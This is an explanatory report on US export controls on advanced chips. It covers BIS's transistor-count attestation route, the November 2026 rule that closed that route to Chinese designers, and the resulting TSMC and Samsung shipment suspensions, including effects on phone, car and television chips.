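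In practice, a Chinese designer using 7 nm had to keep a data-centre chip's TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of the H200's, to avoid both paragraphs. A chip made on the older 16 nm process could have a higher TPP. Nvidia's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, so it falls under neither paragraph. TSMC made it on a refined version of the 16 nm process, with 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, and it has HBM. Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could in principle have ordered a similar chip from TSMC without a licence, though it would have used far more energy per operation than a 7 nm chip.

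Processors for cars and phones had a higher TPP limit of 4,800. That corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is high for a car. The limit on transistor count was often more restrictive for these chips.

All this assumes that the designer is honest. The certificate covers how many transistors a chip has, not what they do. The comparison with the H100 that undermined the 50-billion warning sign also casts doubt on the new limit. Three-eighths of an H100 would have 30 billion transistors and a TPP of roughly 5,900. Real designs can't be divided so neatly because some circuits have to stay whole, but a chip just under the limit could plausibly exceed a TPP of 4,800 on a process as advanced as the H100's. BIS's "very unlikely" is more convincing at 7 nm, where the A100's ratio gives a TPP of about 2,800 for 30 billion transistors. Even that chip would have a high enough performance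 density to fall under 3A090.a. A foundry still had to investigate warning signs, but a designer that lied about performance could get a controlled chip past the transistor check.

### What the industry objected to

The official record of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) lists 15 public comments. In its comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main US chip industry lobby, accepted the need for export controls but argued that the rule also covered many harmless chips.

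The association wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. At 7 nm, 10 billion transistors take up about 110 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, and a chip that small couldn't plausibly reach the thresholds. The argument is weaker for newer nodes, where an eighth of an H100 would have 10 billion transistors, a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a performance density of about 19, enough for 3A090.a. The association offered a narrower exemption for chips without HBM or equivalent connections between dies. This condition would have made such small processors less useful for AI but wouldn't have taken them out of 3A090.a.

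The association made a better case for prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one "multi-project wafer" so that the customers can share the cost of a trial run. Each customer gets a few hundred dies, usually unpackaged. Both attestations require packaging, so a designer that was neither approved nor authorised had no simple way to get its samples. The association argued that nobody could build a significant AI system from so few dies. If BIS wanted a cap, it suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each run. Huawei reportedly obtained more than two million dies through Sophgo, so a cap of 600 would have posed little risk unless a customer could repeat the order under many names. The association also asked BIS to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process.

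The association also complained that a foundry needs the packaging company's certificate before it ships the wafers, when the finished chip doesn't exist yet and the packaging company can only certify a plan. If the formula is enough, this is less of an obstacle than the association suggested, because the node and the area of each die are known in advance. But the foundry still has to trust the packaging company not to change the plan.

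The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory produce an even surface. Dummies don't affect the formula, which uses the die's area, but they could affect the more exact count, because BIS's instructions for it include "active and passive" transistors without saying whether dummies count as either.

The rule requires a foundry that certifies its own packaging to do the work outside D:5 and Macau, but it sets no such condition for an approved packaging company. It also doesn't settle whether approval extends to that company's subsidiaries. The Semiconductor Industry Association also asked BIS to confirm that it does, and that the parent company could certify chips packaged at a Chinese site. That would have made the attestation route more convenient for Chinese designers, because a foreign-owned plant in China could have packaged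 their chips.

BIS had expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That time estimate looks low if a foundry has to determine the status of every design on a shared wafer. But BIS had reasoned that most of the foundries' revenue came from designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, who could continue without a licence. When BIS amended the presumption in April 2026, it changed only the date for authorised designers and adopted none of the association's proposals.

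### Staying at TSMC

The foundry rule covered more nodes than the November 2024 letter and applied to every kind of logic chip, whereas the letter had apparently singled out AI and GPU chips. However, the rule exempted chips that passed the transistor-count test.

BIS didn't mention the letter in the rule, but one clause seems to have been written with such letters in mind. Under that clause, if BIS had exempted an item in the previous twelve months from a licence requirement imposed by individual notice, exports of that item stayed exempt unless BIS took further action. If BIS had cleared particular TSMC chips after the November halt, TSMC could therefore keep shipping them without going through the new tests. BIS doesn't normally publish such exemptions either, so outsiders can't tell how many Chinese designs benefited. BIS also used the rule to write into the regulations its power to notify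 companies individually that goods made abroad are under US jurisdiction.

For other chips, TSMC could use the attestation route. Suppose a Chinese company had designed a 7 nm driving processor of 300 square millimetres. TSMC would multiply the chip's area by the transistor density of its process to get about 27 billion transistors. It could then package the chip in Taiwan and certify the count itself, or get a certificate from an approved company such as ASE and send the wafers there. The finished processors could go to China without a licence if their actual performance was below the thresholds and no other restriction applied, such as an Entity List entry for the customer.

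The Straits Times calls the arrangement a "loophole" in its headline on the November 2026 suspension. BIS created the route deliberately for chips it considered low-risk, so the word better describes the weaknesses of the transistor count. But BIS left itself with little information about how Chinese companies used the route. The quarterly reports and the customer questionnaire applied only to authorised designers, who by definition weren't Chinese. A foundry that shipped a Chinese design based on an attestation had no comparable duty to report it. When BIS cut back the route in November 2026, it said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries abroad.

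## The November 2026 rule and what it changed for foundries

BIS gained this oversight by closing the attestation route to Chinese designers. It still presumes that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a 3A090.a AI chip, but since November 19, 2026, no exception to that presumption has covered a Chinese company's designs. TSMC now needs a US licence to deliver a Chinese company's 16 nm television processor, even if the chip is far too weak for a data centre.

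### Which designers lost the attestation route

BIS's official summary says only that the amendments "reduce the number of pathways" for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. A note in the control list sets out those pathways in three paragraphs, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a guide to the January 2025 rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Paragraph a covers chips from approved and authorised designers, paragraph b lets a foundry certify chips that it packages itself, and paragraph c covers chips from an approved packaging company.

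*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, gives the most detailed account of the amended note. Paragraphs b and c no longer apply if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster also says that the outcome depends on the designer's location or its ultimate parent's headquarters.

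For these designers, only paragraph a remains. Chinese companies can't use that either, because BIS doesn't approve or authorise them.

| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before November 19, 2026 | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Own data sheet, or attestation | Unchanged |
| Authorised, such as an unlisted German company | Own data sheet, or attestation | Unchanged while the status lasts |
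| Chinese company located in China | Attestation | None |
| Located elsewhere, with a Chinese ultimate parent | Attestation | None |
| Located in one of the five added countries, with no Chinese parent | Attestation, or joining the approved list | Joining the approved list |
| Located in another D:1 or D:4 country, such as Vietnam, with no Chinese parent | Attestation, or joining the approved list | Joining the approved list |
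| Located in a country outside all these groups, such as the Philippines | Attestation, or joining the approved list | Unchanged |

A designer must pass separate tests of location and ownership to use the attestation route. A Chinese group's chip team in Munich would fail because of its parent, and a German company's design subsidiary in Shanghai would fail because of its location. A locally owned company in Singapore would also fail on location, but it can apply for the approved list.

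The rule waives the licence requirement for the five added countries if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. A US-owned designer in Singapore may therefore be able to receive its chips without a licence, even if the foundry can't overcome the presumption.

Israel's position is less clear. It is in both D:4 and A:6, and the 2023 licence requirement exempted D:4 countries that were also in Groups A:5 or A:6, which contain closer US partners. Morrison Foerster says the new rule "restores prior license requirements" for the D groups. If BIS restored the exemptions too, Israeli designers can still use the attestation route.

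The November rule formally removed a licence requirement for designers in most allied countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and has now rescinded it. The presumption therefore matters much less for a German-owned customer receiving chips in Germany.

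Some press accounts misdescribe what changed. BIS had already stopped foundries from judging a design's performance by the customer's specifications in January 2025, for designers that were neither approved nor authorised, but the summary of the article by Morales presents this as a new restriction. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, a second-hand summary of reports by the Financial Times, Nikkei Asia and others, says that the rule scrapped an exemption for chips with non-AI uses, such as phone processors. Since January 2025, however, a foundry could use that exemption only after overcoming the presumption. The November rule made the presumption impossible to overcome for Chinese designs, so Faisal is right about the practical result for a Chinese phone chip.

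### A 16 nm chip from Shenzhen under both rules

Suppose a company in Shenzhen has designed a driver-assistance processor with 8 billion transistors for TSMC's 16 nm process. At 29 million transistors per square millimetre, the die covers about 276 square millimetres. The self-driving chip Tesla introduced in 2019 is similar, with 6 billion transistors on 260 square millimetres, and Samsung made it at 14 nm.

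The Shenzhen chip would have a TPP of about 760 if its ratio of computing power to transistors matched that of Nvidia's V100. Neither paragraph of 3A090 applies below 1,600, so the chip's actual performance wouldn't make it a controlled AI chip.

Before November 19, TSMC could have packaged the chip in Taiwan and certified that it had just over a quarter of the permitted 30 billion transistors. If the customer wasn't on the Entity List and nothing else looked suspicious, TSMC could have shipped the processors to Shenzhen without a licence.

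Under the new rule, TSMC can count the transistors and get the same answer, but its certificate no longer has legal effect because the designer is in China. TSMC has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre product and needs a licence to ship it. Removing transistors wouldn't help, since a version with one billion would face the same presumption. The Semiconductor Industry Association's proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would have covered this processor, but BIS doesn't mention one in its summary of the new rule.

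An independent Singaporean company that had designed the same chip could try to join the approved list, and a company in the Philippines could still use TSMC's certificate. The rule therefore treats identical chips differently depending on who designed them, whereas the transistor limits had applied to any designer that used the attestation route.

The Shenzhen company's remaining technical option is to redo the design for a 28 nm process, which lies outside the presumption.

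### Three days' notice

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. An interim final rule is binding before the public has commented on it. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. (Sixty days from publication would end on January 18, a US federal holiday.)

Foundries had more time in January 2025, when BIS did not require them to comply until 15 days after the rule took effect. In the November rule, BIS gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences for computing services they already supplied to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley mentions this grace period for "some affected stakeholders" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

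Foundries' customers got a narrower concession, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments already on their way. Faisal gives December 21 as the last day for such shipments, which is plausible because the thirtieth day fell on a Saturday. The clause is little help to a designer whose wafers were still in the factory on November 19, even if the foundry started them in September, when it could still have certified the finished product.

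BIS may revise the rule in response to the comments, but it adopted none of the Semiconductor Industry Association's earlier proposals, which is a discouraging precedent.

### How BIS judges a licence application

Licence applications go to BIS, which normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The clock can stop while officials wait for more information from the applicant, so the wait may be longer.

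If a Chinese designer's chip falls under 3A090.a, US officials refuse the license application unless they find a strong reason to approve it. BIS extended this presumption of denial for advanced chips to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and to Macau in October 2023, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

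The January 2026 exception that allows case-by-case review of chips such as Nvidia's H200 doesn't suit these Chinese designers. It covers only products already on the market and exported from the United States, and it has conditions meant to protect American buyers. The policy in the Federal Register requires applicants to show that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau also can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia can meet that condition because it sells large numbers of processors at home, but a Chinese designer with no American customers would have a quota of zero.

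A licence for the Shenzhen driving chip is more plausible than one for a Chinese AI processor. The presumption applies regardless of the chip's actual performance, but the designer and the foundry can report that performance to officials in a licence application. Faisal, summarising the Financial Times, reports that industry sources expect BIS to approve licences for consumer phone chips eventually, though with production delays.

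That is a forecast by people in the industry, not a commitment from BIS. The agency promises case-by-case review for the new data-centre licences, but in its summary it makes no such promise for foundry orders. Nor does it say there whether officials will be more lenient towards a chip that counts as 3A090.a only because of the presumption.

The number of applications could itself cause delays. BIS made its estimate of 375 more applications a year while Chinese designers with small chips could still use the attestation route. Now every Chinese design at the affected nodes needs a licence, including processors for televisions and cars that BIS previously considered low-risk.

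### The ultimate-parent test and the Affiliates Rule

The test for whether a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese is older than the November rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg trace it to October 2023, when BIS began requiring licences for controlled chips going to such subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule later cast doubt on this requirement and, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, created an opening for Chinese companies' operations abroad. About a year later, in what NTD calls "unusual weekend guidance", the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China even when they were located elsewhere. In the November rule, BIS describes the requirement as an existing control and now uses the same test to decide who can benefit from a foundry's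 attestation.

The Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule, is a separate measure that took effect on September 29, 2025. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025) explains that it extends Entity List restrictions to foreign affiliates in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more. The rule applies to any listed owner, regardless of nationality. BIS (2025) suspended it in November 2025, after Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but now runs until January 10, 2027.

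For example, the Affiliates Rule does not affect a Shenzhen designer owned by its founders if neither the company nor its founders are on the Entity List. The designer still loses the attestation route because it is Chinese, so the suspension offers no way around the new foundry restrictions.

Conversely, if a listed Chinese company and a Japanese company each owned half of a joint venture in Japan, the Affiliates Rule would extend the Chinese owner's restrictions to the venture once the suspension ended. The ultimate-parent test might not cover it, because with an even split it could be hard to say which company was the ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule also has no 16 nm threshold, so an order at 28 nm could need a licence if the chip was under US jurisdiction and the listed owner's restrictions covered it.

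Minority shareholdings are harder for a foundry to judge. A Chinese investor with 40 per cent of a Singaporean chip designer owns less than half of it and may not be its ultimate parent. But BIS says in its explanation of the data-centre controls that foreign foundries must check customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This may explain why TSMC's guidance covers major shareholders as well as parent companies.

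### Who wrote the rule and why

BIS normally writes its own regulations, but BIS (2026) says in a press release that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The wording suggests that pressure for the rule came from outside the Commerce Department, though BIS doesn't say who proposed the foundry provisions.

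The only purpose given in the press release is to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The release doesn't mention foundries. In the rule's summary, BIS gives oversight as its reason for the foundry changes. A licence requirement provides oversight because officials see each customer and chip before delivery, whereas under the attestation route a foundry could deliver a Chinese design without first asking BIS for a licence.

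이 gives a more specific explanation, that Washington wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries and dividing up the transistors to stay below the limit. This helps explain why BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It explains less about companies in China itself, which could openly use the attestation route and needed no disguise unless they were on the Entity List or lying about the chip.

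The transistor limit applied to each package separately, so splitting a processor into several dies in one package wouldn't have avoided it. A designer could still have ordered small processors in separate packages and connected them on a circuit board, though the connections would have been slower.

The rule also came amid controversy over Nvidia chips reaching China. 이 describes its effects on Korean companies as fallout from the "Jensen Huang affair", named after Nvidia's chief executive. Morrison Foerster refers more cautiously to worldwide attention to the diversion of advanced chips and to predictions of intense oversight by Congress. Neither account shows that the controversy led to the foundry provisions. The controversy concerns finished American-designed processors, whereas the foundry provisions mainly affect chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

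Support from Congress likewise focused on American chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said it would help protect America's lead in AI. The committee described it as a measure against remote access to advanced American AI chips. Moolenaar didn't discuss the consequences for Chinese phone, television or car processors.

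### Reactions from China, Singapore and South Korea

China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the rule went ahead, according to Faisal, who doesn't name any specific measures. A Straits Times headline also described a Chinese warning of retaliation. Beijing could retaliate strongly through its export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components. It paused some of those controls in the same truce that led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, so the January 10 deadline gives both governments something to bargain over.

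Singapore responded more cautiously. In a statement dated November 16, a government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it didn't condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with US authorities, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said Singapore could facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips, according to a Straits Times headline.

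Singapore has reason to cooperate because BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Locally owned Singaporean designers have lost the attestation route even if they have no connection to China.

In South Korea, the concern is lost business. 이 says that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the attestation route. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS approved in January 2025 are Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They keep their approval, but they can no longer use it to clear chips for designers from China, the four affected Southeast Asian countries or Brazil.

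Samsung is exposed in two roles, because it could certify chips both as a foundry and as an approved packaging company. The five other Korean companies depend on foundries and designers for work, so they can lose business when a wafer order is halted, even though they have broken no rule. Korean designers are in a better position, because South Korea is in Group A:5 and they can keep their authorised status while they apply for the approved list.

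## TSMC's suspensions and the limit to 28 and 40 nanometres

From November 19, 2026, a foundry could finish a Chinese customer's 16 nm wafers but needed a US licence to deliver the chips. TSMC and Samsung stopped some deliveries that week. For older processes, TSMC also set conditions that the US rule doesn't appear to require.

### The halt, from November 19

The Financial Times broke the story on Thursday, November 19, the day the rule took effect. TSMC and Samsung had recently told Chinese customers that they would stop shipping certain processors during the licence application process, according to several people whose account the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo relayed (이, 2026, *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*). "Recently" could mean any time after BIS released the rule on November 16, so some customers may have been told before it took effect.

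On Friday, November 20, Reuters added that TSMC had given instructions to stop affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence. The report, carried by The Straits Times, cited two people. TSMC told Reuters by email the same day that it would comply with the regulations and doesn't comment on market rumours.

By Saturday, according to Faisal, Nikkei Asia had reported a wider hold, in which TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers while it reviewed their compliance. Some of the non-Chinese companies may have lost the attestation route because they are in Singapore or Malaysia. Others may be waiting for TSMC to establish who owns them, in which case their shipments could resume without a licence.

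The Financial Times reported a suspension of shipments and Reuters a suspension of orders, a difference that affects how long customers will wait. If TSMC has stopped only deliveries, it can ship finished chips as soon as a licence arrives. If it has also stopped production, customers will have to wait for the licence and then for TSMC to complete a manufacturing process that commonly takes months.

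The two accounts also differ on who must obtain the licence. Reuters' sources spoke of customers obtaining it, while the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *台積電和三星據報暫停出口部分晶片至中國* describes the foundries as the applicants. The Segye Ilbo article supports the Journal's account, saying that BIS places the duty on the foundry or packaging company that exports the chip. In practice, an application needs both the exporter and the chip's designer, because the designer knows what the chip does and who will buy it.

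### How this halt differs from the earlier ones

TSMC had restricted Chinese orders twice in the previous two years. In November 2024 it stopped making 7 nm chips for AI and GPU designers, but reportedly exempted phone and car chips. From January 31, 2025, it stopped shipping Chinese designers' chips at 16/14 nm and below unless an approved company packaged and certified them, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025), which relays a report from the Chinese trade site Jiwei.

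| Start of restriction | Chinese designs affected | What a designer needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 11, 2024 | AI processors and GPUs at 7 nm and below | A US licence |
| January 31, 2025 | Chips at 16/14 nm and below | Approved packaging and a certificate |
| November 19, 2026 | Chips at 16 nm and below | A US licence |

TrendForce reports that the 2025 restriction caused severe delays for designers that had no approved packaging partner. They could solve the problem by finding one, and many did, according to Wccftech's *TSMC To Restrict Orders Below 16nm From China*. The November 2026 suspension combines the broad range of chips covered in 2025 with the licence requirement from 2024, so designers can no longer solve the problem by changing suppliers.

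### What TSMC's guidance adds to the rule

The halt at 16 nm and below follows directly from the rule, but the rest of the reported guidance is partly TSMC's own policy.

Under that guidance, Chinese designers can generally use the 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips don't use HBM or require advanced packaging. "Generally" suggests that TSMC may refuse some orders that meet these conditions and accept some that don't. Reuters doesn't mention TSMC's 22 nm process, a shrunken version of 28 nm that also has flat transistors and so should also be outside the presumption. TSMC may have left it out of the guidance, or the sources may have named only the two most common options.

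TSMC's staff must also look more closely at where a customer operates, its parent companies and major shareholders, who packages its chips and how those chips are shipped. TSMC needs to know the customer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters to apply the rule, but the details of other shareholders seem to go beyond what it needs for that.

The packaging company and the shipping route matter because the customer named on an order may not be the one receiving the chips. If a designer in Taipei asks TSMC to send unpackaged dies to an unfamiliar packaging company that ships mostly to Shenzhen, the order warrants further review even if the designer's ownership raises no concerns. Such checks might have exposed the Sophgo orders, whose chips reportedly left TSMC as unpackaged dies.

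TSMC also checks orders placed through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A company trying to deceive TSMC would now gain most from a front company in Taiwan, Japan or most of Europe, where a designer can still be authorised and clear a chip using its own data sheet.

Some intermediaries are ordinary businesses. Design-service companies turn a client's code into a layout and order the wafers from a foundry in their own name, which helps small designers that TSMC wouldn't deal with directly. Taiwan's Alchip handled TSMC orders for Phytium, a Chinese processor company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2021. An order from a Taiwanese company may therefore be for a Chinese design even when nobody is trying to hide it, so TSMC has to ask whose design it is.

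These checks still depend heavily on documents that the customer supplies. A company register can show that the customer has a parent company in Shenzhen, but not that the customer has privately agreed to pass on the chips.

### Why 28 nm is outside the presumption

TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes are older than the 16/14 nm threshold and use flat transistors, so the presumption doesn't cover them. A foundry can classify a 28 nm chip by its actual performance, as it could before 2025.

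A 28 nm chip could in principle still be a controlled AI chip, because the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies at every node. Performance density is of little use here because it counts only non-planar dies, and 28 nm dies are planar.

A single 28 nm die is unlikely to reach that level. Google's first TPU, an AI processor made at 28 nm on a die of at most 331 square millimetres, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 736. At the same TPP per square millimetre, the largest die a foundry can print, about 850 square millimetres, would have a TPP of roughly 1,900. Three such dies in one package would have a combined TPP of about 5,700.

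This calculation suggests one reason for TSMC to refuse advanced packaging at 28 nm. A customer's chip stays well below the threshold without it, so TSMC hardly needs to examine the design. If TSMC allowed advanced packaging, it would have to recalculate the performance of the whole package, which is the kind of judgement that BIS has been trying to take away from foundries.

Advanced packaging would also let a customer combine dies from different factories. A Chinese designer could order a harmless 28 nm die for external connections from TSMC, supply its own 7 nm processor dies made by SMIC, and ask TSMC to package them together with HBM. TSMC would then have helped to build a modern AI processor, although it made only the 28 nm die.

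A buyer may want the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than the processor, and the licence requirement for HBM stacks does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis has described a scheme in which companies attached HBM to a cheap 16 nm die with weak solder, so that a buyer in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. A 28 nm die would work equally well.

Other US controls support the same conclusion but don't prove it. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the December 2024 restrictions added equipment for producing HBM and for advanced packaging to the list of controlled chipmaking tools. These restrictions limit the machines that China can buy, but they don't forbid TSMC to package a 28 nm chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

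TSMC hasn't explained the two conditions publicly, so these reasons are inferences. Caution after the Sophgo affair could explain the conditions on its own. TSMC also loses little business from them, because hardly any ordinary 28 nm product, such as a Wi-Fi chip or a display controller, uses HBM. The customers most affected are those trying to build AI processors on an old node.

### How good the evidence is

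Most of what is known comes from the Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia, all of which relied at least partly on unnamed sources. The story appeared in many outlets and several languages within three days, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. The Segye Ilbo and Hong Kong Economic Journal articles relay the Financial Times's reporting. DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026) gives the same account of notices to Chinese customers, as does most of *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean site iNews24.

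| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| TSMC will comply with the new rule | TSMC's email to Reuters |
| TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers | Several unnamed people in the Financial Times |
| TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nm and below | Two unnamed people in Reuters |
| 28 nm and 40 nm remain available without HBM or advanced packaging | The same two people, who had reviewed TSMC's guidance |
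| Some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19 | One other unnamed person in Reuters, with direct knowledge |
| TSMC also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers | Nikkei Asia, relayed by Faisal |

The halt very likely happened. Reuters credited the Financial Times with the first report but had its own sources and details. More importantly, the rule made those shipments unlawful without a licence, and TSMC said it would obey the rule.

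The evidence for the 28 nm and 40 nm terms is weaker. Nobody could deduce them from the rule, and TSMC hasn't published the guidance. The only sources are two people who had seen it, and readers can't tell whether they worked for TSMC or for one of its customers, or whether the guidance has changed since. Their account is specific and plausible, but if the guidance leaked, it could still show that they got details wrong.

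The claim about 7 nm is the hardest to assess because Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips. A small 7 nm processor could have legally qualified for the attestation route. TSMC might also have shipped some designs under individual licences or exemptions, and a designer might have understated its chip's performance. A Chinese AI company's use of TSMC's 7 nm process in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules or that the chips were powerful.

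### Samsung's suspension

Samsung also suspended Chinese chip orders, but less is known about the terms of its suspension. The Financial Times identified Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Samsung's Chinese customers. According to Faisal, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung had halted shipments to both. 박 adds that the suspension doesn't cover every chip Samsung supplies to them and that its scale is unconfirmed. No Samsung guidance on older nodes has become public.

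Samsung may find the loss harder to absorb than TSMC will. Its foundry business lost money for five straight quarters up to the first quarter of 2026, and Chinese carmakers were part of its recovery plan. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, which draws on The Korea Herald, reports that Samsung makes 5 nm driving chips for Nio and was discussing 4 nm and 2 nm orders with the electric-car maker BYD. If BYD designs those chips itself, Samsung will now need a licence to deliver them.

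Nio's case also suggests that some Chinese designs may already have had a legal basis other than the attestation route. Nio has announced its own 5 nm driving processor with more than 50 billion transistors, far above the 30 billion that route allowed. If this is the chip Samsung makes, Samsung would have needed a licence or some other authorisation since January 2025. A licence that BIS had already granted might let Samsung keep shipping the chip.

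Samsung has other customers. Beijing Bulletin reports that it has an eight-year Tesla contract worth about $16.5 billion and work for Nvidia, and that its advanced production lines were already at full capacity in early 2026. If that is still true, Samsung can probably offer some of the space to another customer, though a new one would need months to prepare a design.

### Phones, televisions and cars

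The suspension affects far more than AI processors because the presumption applies regardless of what a chip is for. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, as relayed by Faisal, the affected customers include Xiaomi, which designs some of its own phone processors, and many Chinese developers of car chips.

*中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), an article on the Japanese phone site すまほん!!, asks whether Xiaomi's XRING O3 processor is in danger. TSMC made the O3's predecessor, the XRING O1 of 2025, at 3 nm, with 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres. That was well within the limit of 30 billion transistors, so Xiaomi could have used the attestation route for it. A similar chip would now need a licence, which is why the O3 might be in danger.

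TSMC's older processes cannot make a chip like Xiaomi's O1. At 28 nm, a square millimetre holds about 15 million transistors, by a common industry estimate. The O1's 19 billion transistors would cover more than 1,200 square millimetres, which is larger than any die a foundry can print and more than ten times the area of the original. To fit the design on a 28 nm die, Xiaomi would have to remove most of the functions that make it a modern phone processor.

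The consequences for Chinese phone makers are narrower than some accounts imply. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, lists Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as brands that get phone processors from TSMC. But most of their phones use processors designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are on the approved list and can keep ordering from TSMC. Xiaomi can therefore keep selling phones, but it may have to buy more chips from foreign designers and use fewer of its own. A rule about AI chips could thus help American and Taiwanese phone-chip suppliers compete against a Chinese rival.

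Car companies have less freedom to switch. A carmaker that has built its driver-assistance software around its own processor would have to adapt and retest that software for another designer's chip, and safety checks would add to the time. Even a temporary halt could therefore delay a new model, unless the company has enough chips in stock.

There is less evidence about television chips. Morales names them among the products under threat, but no maker of them has publicly reported a halted order. Any Chinese design at 16 nm or below is legally exposed. Simpler television chips made at 28 nm should be unaffected, since they rarely need HBM or elaborate packaging.

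The forecast that BIS will eventually license phone processors may come from a single person. 박's version of the Financial Times report quotes only one person, who also warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers plan launches around fixed dates, so a licence that arrives three months late may be of little use for that year's model. The timing is also bad for Chinese technology companies, which were already short of components because of record memory prices and limited capacity at SMIC, as 信報財經新聞 reports.

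### How much revenue TSMC could lose

TSMC hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from the orders it halted. Wccftech reported in early 2025 that 16 nm orders made up less than 10 per cent of the total, but that figure covers customers from every country and doesn't include the 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm chips that Chinese companies order.

China's share of TSMC's revenue gives a better upper limit. According to TSMC's quarterly figures, it was about 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and between 7 and 9 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the location of the customer's headquarters, so the figure roughly matches the group of companies that the rule treats as Chinese. However, it includes revenue from older nodes that those companies can still use.

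In 2025 about four-fifths of TSMC's wafer revenue came from 20 nm and smaller processes. If Chinese customers, with an 8 per cent share of revenue, had bought the same mix as everyone else, roughly 6.5 per cent of TSMC's revenue would be at risk. The real figure is probably lower, because US rules already kept Chinese designers from ordering the large AI processors that account for much of TSMC's revenue at the newest nodes. However, Chinese makers of bitcoin-mining machines, such as Bitmain, raise the figure by ordering small chips on very advanced processes.

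TSMC would lose the whole amount only if BIS refused every licence and no other customer wanted the capacity, and neither is likely. Beijing Bulletin describes capacity at TSMC as tight enough to send large customers to Samsung, so TSMC should be able to resell much of the freed capacity, at least on its most sought-after processes. The suspension is a much bigger problem for TSMC's Chinese customers than for TSMC.

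### Licences and resumed orders

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that BIS has licensed any of the halted orders or that either foundry has resumed shipping them. Only two weeks have passed, and a decision can take 90 days or more. Companies that only had to prove who owns them could return as customers sooner. News of an approval would probably come from a customer or unnamed sources.

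## What an AI chip loses at 28 nanometres without HBM

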